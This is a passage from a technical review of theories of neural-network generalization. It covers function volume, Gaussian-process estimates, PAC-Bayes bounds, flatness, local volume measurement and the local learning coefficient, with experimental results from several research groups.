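The inequality allows a simple function to have a small volume, and it would also hold if every function had the same volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument determines the form a bias must take but doesn't prove that a bias exists. The evidence that it exists comes from the sampling. They also looked for the bias in larger networks by recording how 250 randomly drawn convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image) labelled 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The labellings with larger estimated volumes were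 again simpler, meaning that fewer images had a nearby input with a different label.

A bias toward simple functions helps a network generalize only if the target function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on more complex targets, its error on unseen inputs rose, and it didn't generalize on random targets.

The bias also depends on the architecture. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof about the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. With random weights and no added constant, a perceptron is equally likely to output 1 for any number of inputs. On seven-bit inputs, it therefore outputs 0 for every input in about one of every 128 random draws of the weights. If coin flips set the 128 outputs, this would happen once in 2^128 tries. The same work proved that this bias grows stronger with each added layer in infinitely wide ReLU networks. Deep networks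 that replace the ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh can lose the bias. If their weights have a large enough variance, they enter what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and P(f) becomes closer to uniform.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used this regime to weaken the simplicity bias. On problems with binary inputs, networks with a weaker bias generalized worse when the target was simple. They accurately predicted which functions trained networks would compute from the prior and the number of training errors that functions of each complexity make. They concluded that generalization needs structured data and a bias just strong enough to cancel the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Zipf's law describes the same balance,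 since each doubling of the rank brings in twice as many functions as the last, each with half the volume.

### Estimating volume with a Gaussian process

Direct sampling stops working after a few dozen inputs, because any one labelling becomes too rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues turned to an approximation for very wide networks. A random network's output for an image is a sum of contributions from the neurons in its last hidden layer, each multiplied by an independent random weight. With enough neurons, the sum follows a bell curve. The outputs z₁, …, z_m for m images then follow a joint bell curve with a covariance matrix K, which depends on the architecture, the prior and the images but not on the labels. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. If a positive output means one class and a negative output the other, then

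P(S) = probability that every zᵢ has the sign that its label yᵢ requires

The same formula gives P(f) when the list of images includes the test images and the labels are the network's own predictions.

An example with two images shows where the bias comes from. If the outputs of random networks on the two images have a correlation of 0.9, the networks give both images the same label 86% of the time. Each of the two labellings that give the images the same label therefore has a volume of 0.43, and each of the two that give them different labels has a volume of 0.07. Over thousands of images, this effect can give a labelling that puts similar images in the same class a much larger volume than one that separates them.

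The probability has no simple formula when there are many images. Most of this work estimates it by expectation propagation, a method that replaces a distribution that is hard to compute with a bell curve and improves the fit one label at a time. For ten MNIST images, Valle Pérez and colleagues could check the estimates against 10^7 random draws of a network with two hidden layers of 784 neurons, and the estimates correlated well with the observed frequencies. They could not do this for 1,000 images, so they compared expectation propagation with the Laplace approximation and found that the two values of ln P(S) differed by less than about 10%. Even so, if ln P(S) is −300, a 10% difference changes the volume by a factor of about 10^13. The bound on the test error, however, depends on the volume only through its logarithm.

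### Two guarantees

Two theorems limit the error in terms of volume. The earlier one is McAllester's bound for a single function with zero training error, (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m. Instead of using one error threshold for all k-bit functions, as the description-length argument did, it gives each function its own threshold, chosen so that a function with a larger error fits the data by luck with probability at most δP(f). Since the volumes P(f) add up to 1, the probability that some function fits the data while exceeding its threshold is at most δ. For P(f) = 10^−20, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is (46.05 + 3.00)/1,000, or about 4.9%.

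This guarantee holds regardless of how training found the function. It also holds for any prior fixed before anyone sees the training labels, although a poorly chosen prior gives a weak bound. But the guarantee can't be used to prove that one function generalizes better than another.

The other theorem replaces the volume of one function with the volume of all functions that fit. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove it for two-class problems in which some function under the prior labels everything correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, and probability at least 1 − γ over a function h drawn from the posterior,

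−ln(1 − ε(h)) < (ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (m − 1)

where ε(h) is the true error of h. A function with P(f) = 10^−20 that fits S is one part of P(S), so P(S) is at least that large and usually much larger. If it is 10^−10, with m = 1,000 and δ = γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.036 and the error is below 3.5%.

This is a sufficient condition for the volume hypothesis. When P(S) is large enough for the size of the training set, at least a fraction 1 − γ of the volume of weights that fit the training set generalizes well. The theorem doesn't bound the error on the rest, so it covers gradient descent only if gradient descent isn't too biased toward those weights.

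If an optimizer reaches every function with at most c times its posterior probability, the chance that it lands in the bad fraction is at most cγ. Reducing γ by a factor of c to compensate adds ln c to the numerator of the bound. For c = 1,000,000 and 1,000 training examples, this raises the bound by about 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee can therefore be useful even if the optimizer samples the posterior rather inaccurately. But a procedure designed to find bad solutions, such as training on an attack set, can exceed any reasonable c. It also leaves P(S) unchanged, so the bound is the same for a poisoned network as for an ordinary one.

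The gap between the bound and the true error depends on the learning curve. Since P(S) is a product of past accuracies, ln(1/P(S)) is roughly the sum of the expected errors on all the examples so far. Dividing by m gives their average, whereas the current error is the last point on the curve. If the error falls in proportion to m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the bound falls at the same rate. Under an additional assumption about the variance of the errors, the bound ends up at 1/(1 − α) times the true error, which is twice the true error when α = 0.5.

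PAC-Bayes bounds can also use a distribution over weights around one trained network, as most flatness-based bounds do. Valle-Pérez and Louis show that the KL divergence in these bounds never increases when distributions over weights are replaced by the corresponding distributions over functions. For example, counting all 100! orderings of a 100-neuron hidden layer instead of one lowers ln(1/P(S)) by about 364. With 10,000 examples, this lowers the right-hand side of the bound by 0.036.

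Valle Pérez and colleagues had already tried a slightly different version of the bound, for the expected error, in 2018. They split the ten classes of each dataset, including Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), into two groups of five and trained on 10,000 images.

| Data | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
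| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound puts the datasets in the right order, and it also rose with the error as more of the training labels were replaced with random ones. For the convolutional network, the bound of 13.4% on MNIST implies that P(S) was around 10^−620, and the bound of 48.5% on CIFAR-10 implies about 10^−2,900. The probability of labelling 10,000 images correctly by flipping coins is about 10^−3,010, and a P(S) that small gives a bound of about 50%, the error rate of guessing. The CIFAR-10 bounds are therefore correctly the highest but guarantee almost nothing. On Fashion-MNIST, the two networks have nearly the same error, and the bound is lower for the one with the slightly higher error. In 2020, Valle-Pérez and Louis extended the tests to 19 architectures and five datasets.

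### Does SGD find functions in proportion to their volume?

To apply the P(S) bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the region of zero training error roughly evenly. They tested this only on the seven-input network, using variants of SGD because plain SGD often failed to reach zero error. Mingard and colleagues tested it on larger networks. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons was trained on 10,000 MNIST images to separate even from odd digits. The test set had only 100 images, and two trained networks counted as the same function if they labelled all 100 identically. That leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions that fit the training set. A larger test set would have split the networks into so many functions that hardly any would have appeared more than once.

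They trained the network from a million random starts, stopped each run as soon as it had no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated the posterior P(f)/P(S) by drawing a million functions from the Gaussian process conditioned on the training labels. They used a squared-error loss, for which this conditioning has an exact formula, so the main comparison didn't depend on expectation propagation.

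The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both samples, and each function's probabilities in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for a network that reads IMDb film reviews word by word, and for a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. The correlation also held for four optimizers related to SGD.

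These results are strong evidence against the idea that gradient descent must supply most of the bias toward good solutions. But the agreement across 913 functions is less surprising than it seems. Mingard and colleagues also found that networks misclassify different test images almost independently, and that a few hard images cause most of the errors. The probability of a function is then close to the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. If the same few images are hard for both SGD and the Gaussian process, their probabilities for hundreds of functions will match.

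They explain the match by arguing that a function with a much larger volume will usually also have a larger basin of attraction. If volumes differ by 20 orders of magnitude, an optimizer would need a very strong bias toward small-volume functions to reverse the order. They compare this to evolution, where random mutation tends to discover common molecular shapes long before rare ones, even if selection would favor the rare ones. The argument is plausible but not a proof. If it is right, the match should weaken when the differences in volume are small.

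When 20% of the training labels were randomized, the functions common to both samples still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the optimizer's runs. The optimizer's average test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. On noisy data, sampling by volume would have generalized much better than gradient descent. In Pakman and colleagues' experiment with 30 training digits, gradient descent generalized better, so neither method is better in general.

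Training settings also affect generalization. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, raising the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 increased the average test error on MNIST from 1.13% to 2.67%. The posterior was the same in both cases, so volume can't explain the difference. Mingard and colleagues therefore think volume mostly explains why networks generalize at all, but look to the details of training for how to gain the last few percentage points of accuracy.

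### Function volume against flatness

If P(f) is the better measure, it should predict test error in cases where flatness fails. Zhang and colleagues tested this on networks that all fit the same training set but generalize to very different degrees. They used the attack sets that Wu and colleagues had introduced, varying the size of these sets from zero to the size of the real training set. One task was to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 500 training and 1,000 test images. The other was to separate cars from cats in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training and 2,000 test images. The networks were a fully connected one, with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around the solution.

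With plain SGD, log P(f) followed test accuracy closely in all three combinations they tried. Flatness also correlated with accuracy, but with much more scatter. They then switched to Adam and to Entropy-SGD, a variant that explicitly rewards flat regions. For the fully connected network, accuracy's correlation with flatness broke down under both optimizers, while its correlation with log P(f) looked almost the same as before. The correlation with flatness broke down less severely for ResNet-50 trained with Adam. They also tried two sharpness measures based on the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the correlation broke down under Adam in the same way.

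They also rescaled a network in the middle of training. The fully connected network reached zero training error on MNIST after 140 passes through the data. Over the next few hundred passes, its sharpness kept falling while log P(f) stayed constant, because the loss continued to shrink but the predictions stayed the same. At pass 639 they rescaled the network by a factor of 5.9. The sharpness jumped, while log P(f), as expected, didn't change. The rescaled point was so steep that the next steps of SGD moved the network away from its solution. It briefly computed functions of larger volume that no longer fit the training data, then returned to almost the same function as before, and the sharpness fell again. With a factor of 5.0, the sharpness still jumped but the network kept its solution. The 5.9 result supports the reply that ordinary training avoids lopsided solutions, but the results with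 Adam show that flatness can fail to predict generalization even without artificial rescaling.

The success of log P(f) needs careful reading, because its definition here includes the network's predictions on the test images. For a function that fits S,

ln P(f) = ln P(S) + ln P(f|S)

All the networks being compared have the same training set, so ln P(S) is constant and only the second term, ln P(f|S), varies. This is the log probability that a random network that fits the training set would label the test images in exactly this way. Suppose such networks get each test image wrong with an independent probability of 10%. Each additional mistake then multiplies P(f|S) by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so ln P(f) falls linearly as the test error rises. Mingard and colleagues had suggested this kind of explanation for a similar pattern in their own data.

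We should therefore expect the close correlation whenever the Gaussian process is itself a good classifier for the task. The correlation shows that most of the fitting volume generalizes, which is the volume hypothesis, and that poisoned networks compute functions with far less volume. But log P(f) ranks the networks by how well their test predictions agree with those of a second, accurate model. Flatness uses only the training data, which makes it harder to predict generalization. The single-function bound doesn't explain the correlation, since it gives only an upper limit on the error, and Zhang and colleagues say that their main result still needs a proper theory.

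### What the Gaussian process leaves out

Apart from those for the seven-input network, almost all the volumes are estimates. The Gaussian process assumes infinite width, and for architectures such as ResNet-50, researchers also have to estimate its covariance matrix from a limited number of random networks. Expectation propagation adds another error, whose direction is uncertain. Valle Pérez and colleagues thought that it overestimated probabilities, but Mingard and colleagues later concluded that it underestimates them, especially for complex functions. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying all the estimates in an experiment by a constant, which was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. This correction doesn't change the ranking of functions within an experiment, but the absolute volumes are rough.

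The results also depend on the prior more than the seven-input experiment suggests. With a weight variance of 1.0 for the fully connected network, the bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, although MNIST is easier. After training, the measured variance of the weights was about a tenth of what Valle Pérez and colleagues had assumed. When they used the measured values in the prior, the bound was above 50% at every level of label noise. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than volume alone would.

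More fundamentally, a Gaussian process of this kind can't learn features. Training an ordinary network changes its hidden layers, which can separate the representations of two images that were initially similar. In the infinite-width limit, the covariance matrix K fixes the similarity of every pair of images before any labels are used, and the labels only determine how to combine those similarities. Such a model can't show any benefit from learned features or any effect of width. Valle-Pérez and Louis list width and the choice of optimizer among the effects their calculation can't capture.

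This objection applies to the estimate of P(f), not to P(f) itself. In a network of finite width, the weight settings that fit the data can have quite different hidden layers from typical random ones, and P(f) counts all of these settings. But the objection does limit what the comparisons with SGD can show. Mingard and colleagues used wide networks and tasks easy enough for fixed similarities between inputs to work well. They note that another group, which approximated Bayesian networks of finite width by sampling, found larger differences from SGD. Where feature learning matters most, a mismatch between SGD and the Gaussian process could mean that SGD departs from the network's posterior, or only that the Gaussian process approximates that posterior poorly.

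### Volume that counts only later examples

Even an exact value of P(S) could mislead someone choosing between models. Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, accept that the marginal likelihood is formally linked to generalization. For models with a bounded likelihood, earlier work had derived PAC-Bayes bounds that improve as the marginal likelihood rises. But a better bound doesn't imply a lower error, and they argue that the marginal likelihood can rank models in the wrong order. This happened with models A and B earlier, because poor early predictions permanently lower P(S).

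Their remedy is a conditional marginal likelihood, which sets aside the first k examples and scores the model only on the rest:

P(S) / P(S_k) = a_(k+1) × … × a_m

Here S_k is the set of the first k examples, and the factors aᵢ are the same successive accuracies as before. In a hypothetical case with 100 examples, model C is right half the time on the first 50 and 98% of the time on the rest, while model D is right 90% of the time throughout. D's fitting volume is nearly 10^11 times as large as C's, even though C is much more accurate after the first 50 examples. Over the last 50, C scores 0.36 and D scores 0.005, so the conditional version ranks them correctly.

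P(S)/P(S_k) is the fraction, by volume, of the region fitting the first k examples that also fits the remaining ones. Using this fraction amounts to replacing the original prior with one conditioned on those k examples, and Lotfi and colleagues connect it to PAC-Bayes bounds whose priors are also conditioned on part of the data. They also conclude that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to the marginal likelihood and to generalization.

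What the conditional score measures depends on k. At k = 0, it measures the whole fitting volume, including the effect of poor early predictions. At k = m − 1, it measures how accurately random networks that fit the other m − 1 examples predict the one held out, which is ordinary validation. As k grows, the score becomes a better guide to test error because it relies less on the size of the low-loss region and more on accuracy measured directly.

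## Measuring the volume around one trained network, 2020 to 2025

The function volume P(f) adds up weight settings from all over weight space, so for large networks researchers have estimated it by treating the network as infinitely wide. The local volume V(w₀) needs no such assumption, because anyone with a trained network can move its weights and record how the loss changes. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, which also appeared at a workshop in 2020, turned this into a volume estimate. They took the region around a solution w₀ to be the nearby points with a loss below 0.1, and measured it in four steps:

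1. Draw a direction u at random, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move away from w₀ along u and find the distance r(u) at which the loss reaches 0.1.
3. Raise r(u) to the power N, the number of weights.
4. Repeat this for 3,000 directions, average the results, and multiply by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

In symbols,

V = ω_N × average of r(u)^N,  with ω_N = π^(N/2) / Γ(1 + N/2)

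where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions, this amounts to cutting a shape into thin wedges around a central point. Each wedge has an area proportional to the square of its length. The result is the local volume V(w₀), with ordinary geometric volume in place of a prior.

Huang and colleagues trained poisoned networks to get solutions that generalized to varying degrees. Wu and colleagues had put wrong labels on their attack set, whereas Huang and colleagues kept the correct labels and penalized the network for giving them a high probability. They controlled how badly the network generalized by changing the share of poison examples in each training step. They trained a six-layer network on the swiss roll, a task of separating two classes of points that wind around each other in the plane, and the image network ResNet-18 on the house-number dataset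 SVHN. They used SVHN's 531,000 extra images as poison for the second task.

On SVHN, ordinary training reached 97.1% test accuracy and poisoned training reached 28.2%, both with 100% training accuracy. On both tasks, the logarithm of the volume closely tracked test accuracy, and this held for several loss thresholds. The regions around good SVHN solutions were at least 10^10,000 times as large as those around bad ones. Radii 9% longer are enough to produce that ratio in a network of 269,722 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

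When poisoned training started from points along an ordinary swiss-roll training run, it always found a bad solution nearby, with test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run ended at 98.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that random search, and by extension gradient descent, avoids bad solutions because their regions are so small.

They also explained why flat solutions should generalize. Small changes to the weights move the boundary between the classes. If the boundary runs far from the training points, these changes don't affect how the network classifies them, so the loss stays low. A poisoned network fits many points on small islands and peninsulas of the right class, so even a slight movement of the boundary misclassifies them. This explanation implies that a preference for flat solutions should fail when the correct boundary has to pass close to the data. Huang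 and colleagues built such a task from rings of red and blue points. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, the network learned a circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, it learned a boundary around individual red points instead.

### Why random directions miss most of the volume

For a network with 3.4 million weights, measuring the radius 1% too short makes the estimated volume too small by a factor of about 10^14,840. More seriously, the measured radii are systematically too short in high dimensions.

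Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half of its axes of radius 1 and the other half of radius 10. Along a direction u with components uᵢ, the distance to the edge satisfies

1/r(u)² = Σᵢ uᵢ²/Rᵢ²

A random direction in 1,000 dimensions has nearly equal shares of its squared length along the short and long axes. The sum is therefore close to the average of 1/Rᵢ², which is 0.505, and r(u) is close to 1.41. But the ellipsoid's volume depends on the product of its axes, so a ball of equal volume has a radius equal to their geometric mean, √10 ≈ 3.16. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by a factor of (3.16/1.41)^1,000, or about 10^352.

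The formula is still correct on average over all directions, but nearly all of that average comes from directions with about 99% of their squared length along the long axes. A random direction has roughly a 1 in 10^350 chance of being one of these, so using three million directions instead of 3,000 would make no practical difference.

For a quadratic loss, a typical estimate depends on the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, whereas the volume depends on their product, so in practice the method is closer to a measure of sharpness. It would rank a ball of radius 3.16 far above the ellipsoid, although the two have the same volume. Some of the factor of 10^10,000 on SVHN could therefore come from differences in shape. Fan and colleagues, who later used the same estimator on networks trained on different amounts of data, point out that the opposite error is also possible, because a random direction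 may line up with a rare flat axis and make a small region look large. They argue that such errors don't matter as long as the real differences in volume are larger, which is true, but checking this requires some idea of how large the errors are.

### Measuring along flatter directions

Scherlis and Belrose changed the method in three ways. The first was importance sampling, which draws the influential directions more often and then corrects for having done so. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1, chosen to stretch the flat directions. They then measure the radius r along v = Pu and use

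V = ω_N × average of (r/|v|)^N

In the ellipsoid example, the ideal P multiplies the short axes by 1/√10 and the long ones by √10. Every direction then has r/|v| = √10, so one sample gives the exact volume. The axes are unknown for a real network, but the Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, called its second moment. Scherlis and Belrose use these averages as a rough guide to curvature and stretch the weights whose averages are small.

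The second change was to measure volume under a Gaussian prior, which keeps it finite. The method integrates the prior's density along each ray instead of using r^N. The third was to define the neighbourhood by KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This requires no labels, and the divergence is exactly zero at w₀ even if training stopped before reaching a minimum of the loss. A KL neighbourhood contains only networks that behave almost like the original, so it is usually much smaller than a low-loss region.

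Scherlis and Belrose's estimates are in practice lower bounds, because an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has at most a 10^−k chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of 10^k. So among several choices of P, the one that gives the largest estimate is almost certainly the most accurate. Comparisons between networks can still be misleading because P may suit one network better than another, so they report the uncorrected estimates alongside the corrected ones.

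Scherlis and Belrose first tried the method on a network of 4,810 weights that classifies small images of handwritten digits. Correcting with Adam's second moments or the diagonal of the Hessian gave much larger estimates than using no correction. The full Hessian hardly helped, although in theory it should have been the best choice. They found this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at w₀ may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the whole neighbourhood.

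They then compared an ordinary and a poisoned ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network ended training with a smaller local volume, with or without importance sampling. The difference also appeared when they measured KL divergence on the clean training images, which both networks classify equally well. The method can therefore detect poor generalization without test data or the poison set, which the P(f) comparisons of Zhang and colleagues could not do.

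Until about step 30,000, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison term at first only slowed learning. Local volume tends to shrink as a network learns, so slower learning would leave it larger. The order reversed around the time the poisoned network's validation and poison losses diverged sharply. A large volume may therefore mean only that a network is undertrained. Volume can indicate the generalization gap only among networks that fit the training data about equally well, and even for those the experiment provides just one comparison between an ordinary network and one trained to generalize poorly.

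In the language model Pythia 31M, local volume fell steeply at the start of training and then roughly exponentially. The final estimate, one in 10^360,000,000, is hard to take literally because it corresponds to a description length of about 39 bits for each of the 31 million weights, which is longer than a plain file that stores each weight in 32 bits. Either the estimate is far too low, or the starting distribution is a poor prior for weights that training has moved a long way, or both. A poor prior would also affect comparisons between networks, because under a Gaussian prior a network with larger weights has a smaller local volume even if its neighbourhood is just as wide. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, but they are somewhat reassured that the estimates fall during training and are lower for overfitted networks, as they had predicted.

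Scherlis and Belrose also varied the threshold ε. For Pythia, the volume grew roughly in proportion to ε^(N/2), as it would for a bowl that curves upward in all N directions. Other researchers had found much smaller exponents in neural networks. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their use of KL divergence or the Gaussian prior explains the difference, but their use of random rays could also explain it. If the loss is w₁² and a second weight has no effect, the low-loss region is a strip of width 2√ε, and its prior volume is proportional to ε^(1/2). A random ray almost never runs exactly along the strip, so it leaves the strip at a distance r proportional to √ε. With N = 2, the average of r² over any fixed set of such rays is then proportional to ε, so the estimated exponent is N/2 = 1, twice the true value.

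### The local learning coefficient

The exponent is the central quantity in singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose loss doesn't curve upward in every direction. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to a single trained network. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

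V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

up to a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The loss here is the average over all possible data, and in practice researchers substitute the training loss. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, then λ = 1/4. With N weights λ is never more than N/2, the value for a minimum that curves in every direction.

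Halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to the description. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) builds on this connection and proves that some two-part code, which describes first a network and then the data, has an excess length that depends on the LLC.

The LLC avoids the rescaling objection. In the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, the loss stays within ε of zero as long as w₁w₂ is within √(2ε) of 1, so λ = 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second point is fifty times as sharp. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters λ.

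Watanabe's main result connects λ to the fitting volume. For the gradual version of P(S), restricted to the neighbourhood of a minimum w*,

−ln P(S) ≈ mL(w*) + λ ln m

This quantity is called the free energy. The second term arises because, after m examples, only settings with a loss within about 1/m of the minimum keep much posterior probability, and their volume is about c(1/m)^λ. MacKay's formula contains the same term with N/2 in place of λ, since each of the N eigenvalues in his determinant grows in proportion to m. If two solutions have equal training loss and LLCs of 100 and 120, then with 50,000 examples the first has about 10^94 times the posterior probability of the second, ignoring the constants c.

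### Estimating the exponent by sampling

To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues draw weight settings near the trained network w₀ from the distribution

q(w) ∝ exp( −tL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w₀|² ),  with t = m/ln m

The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the samples near w₀. The estimate is

λ̂ = t × (average loss of the samples − loss at w₀)

The formula holds if the volume grows as ε^λ. The density of volume at excess loss ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this density by e^(−tε) gives an average excess loss of λ/t, and multiplying by t recovers λ. With 50,000 training examples, t is about 4,620, so an average excess loss of 0.05 gives an LLC of about 231.

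The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/2) [ t∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w₀) ] + √η ξ

where L_B is the loss on a small batch of examples, η is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. A step costs about as much as an ordinary training step.

Lau and colleagues found that the step size was the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation overflows. They recommend adjusting η until the Metropolis acceptance probability, a standard check on numerical error, averages 0.90 to 0.95. They also discard the samples drawn before the loss stops rising. In one set of experiments, they kept only the last 10% of each run. If the loss is still drifting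 upward, even slowly, the estimate can be much too low.

For γ they suggest 1 to 10. In a quadratic bowl with curvatures hᵢ, the estimate works out to

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + γ/t)

A direction adds nearly ½ if its curvature is far above γ/t and almost nothing if it is far below. The choice of γ therefore determines which directions count as flat. If γ is very large, the pull toward w₀ outweighs the loss and mainly determines the samples.

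The clearest sign of failure is a negative estimate, since a true LLC cannot be negative. It means the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that if w₀ lies on a straight slope with gradient g, the estimate is exactly −t²|g|²/γ. With t = 4,620 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.01 gives an estimate of about −2,100, even though the slope has no curvature. This makes estimates from the middle of training especially hard to interpret.

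In 2019, Imai proposed an alternative that multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by t², so it doesn't need the loss at w₀. On the same slope it gives +2,100. As an estimate of λ, this looks more reasonable but is just as wrong. The variance also includes noise from measuring the loss on small batches. In Cai's experiments with MNIST networks, this noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance after 40 passes through the data. Cai estimated the noise by measuring the loss several times at each sampled point, then subtracted it. The corrected values fell and later rose in all five training runs, whereas the raw variance kept falling between passes 40 and 100.

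The estimator's accuracy is known only for special models. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU, because a formula gives their learning coefficients. The estimates were close to the theoretical values for networks of up to 100 million weights. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) devised a stricter test, in which the exact LLC is known at each solution. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, those with the smallest λ. At step sizes where its average error was near zero, many of its runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, worked over a wider range of settings and more often ranked solutions correctly.

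RMSProp-SGLD's failures are also easier to notice, because it returns errors or values far above N/2 when the step size is too large. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that no existing theorem guarantees either method works here. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, which is false for a linear network with two or more layers.

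Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, used a different sampler on a network with a reported 20,601 weights that solves a heat equation. The estimated LLC was about 9.5 for every random start, batch size and learning rate tried, even though the final weights differed greatly. The estimate does depend on the assumed size of the errors in the equation, and assuming a much smaller size often made it negative. The agreement between runs shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that 9.5 is the true exponent.

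### From the exponent back to a volume

The LLC gives the rate at which the volume shrinks, but not its size. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and c = 10^−20, and another has λ = 20 and c = 1. At a threshold of 0.1, their volumes are 10^−30 and 10^−20, so the second is larger. At 0.001, they are 10^−50 and 10^−60, so the first is larger. A lower LLC guarantees a larger volume only when the threshold is small enough, and λ alone doesn't determine how small that is. In the two-weight network, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same λ, but their local volumes under a normal prior differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume itself partly for this reason.

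Sampling can also yield a volume, through a method called thermodynamic integration. Let

Z(t) = ∫ e^(−tL(w)) p(w) dw

At t = 0 this is 1, the whole prior, and at t = m it is the gradual version of P(S). As *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration* (2017) shows in a few lines, the derivative of ln Z(t) is minus the average loss of samples drawn at that t. Adding up these averages gives the volume:

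ln Z(m) = −∫₀^m (average loss at t) dt

An LLC estimate uses the average loss at a single t. Thermodynamic integration repeats the sampling at many values of t between 0 and m, so it takes many times as much compute.

*Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) describes this calculation starting from the prior. *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019) starts from a quadratic bowl fitted around the solution to measure a single neighbourhood. The bowl's volume has an exact formula, so sampling is needed only to estimate the difference between the bowl and the real loss surface.

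Thermodynamic integration should have far smaller errors than random rays if the sampler works. If λ = 231 and the average excess loss is λ/t, then ln Z falls by about 1,417 between t = 10 and t = 4,620. A 5% error in every average would change the volume estimate by a factor of about 10^31, whereas the ray method was wrong by a factor of 10^352 on an ellipsoid with only 1,000 dimensions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest using thermodynamic integration to check their own estimates.

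### Does a lower exponent mean a smaller gap?

In theory, the exponent λ should predict the gap better than the volume does. The comparison of models A and B showed that the gap depends on the proportion by which P(S) falls with each new example. By Watanabe's formula, an additional example lowers ln P(S) by the unavoidable loss plus λ ln(m + 1) − λ ln m, and this difference between the logarithmic terms is about λ/m. The expected test loss of a Bayesian prediction, which averages over the whole posterior, therefore exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/m. With λ = 200 and 50,000 examples, the excess is 0.004 nats. The constant c can change the volume enormously but does not affect this result. However, the result holds for large m and for Bayesian averaging, whereas gradient descent produces a single network.

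For networks trained in the usual way, the evidence is mostly correlational. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while varying the learning rate, the batch size or the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next). In each case, the settings that gave higher test accuracy also gave a lower LLC, even though most runs ended with a training loss near zero. This is a more demanding comparison than one with poisoned networks, because all these networks were trained normally. It also covers batch size, whose effect Mingard and colleagues could not explain by function volume. But it involves only one architecture and one dataset, and the training settings could affect accuracy and the LLC through separate mechanisms. The true LLC of a ResNet is unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing only networks that differ in one respect.

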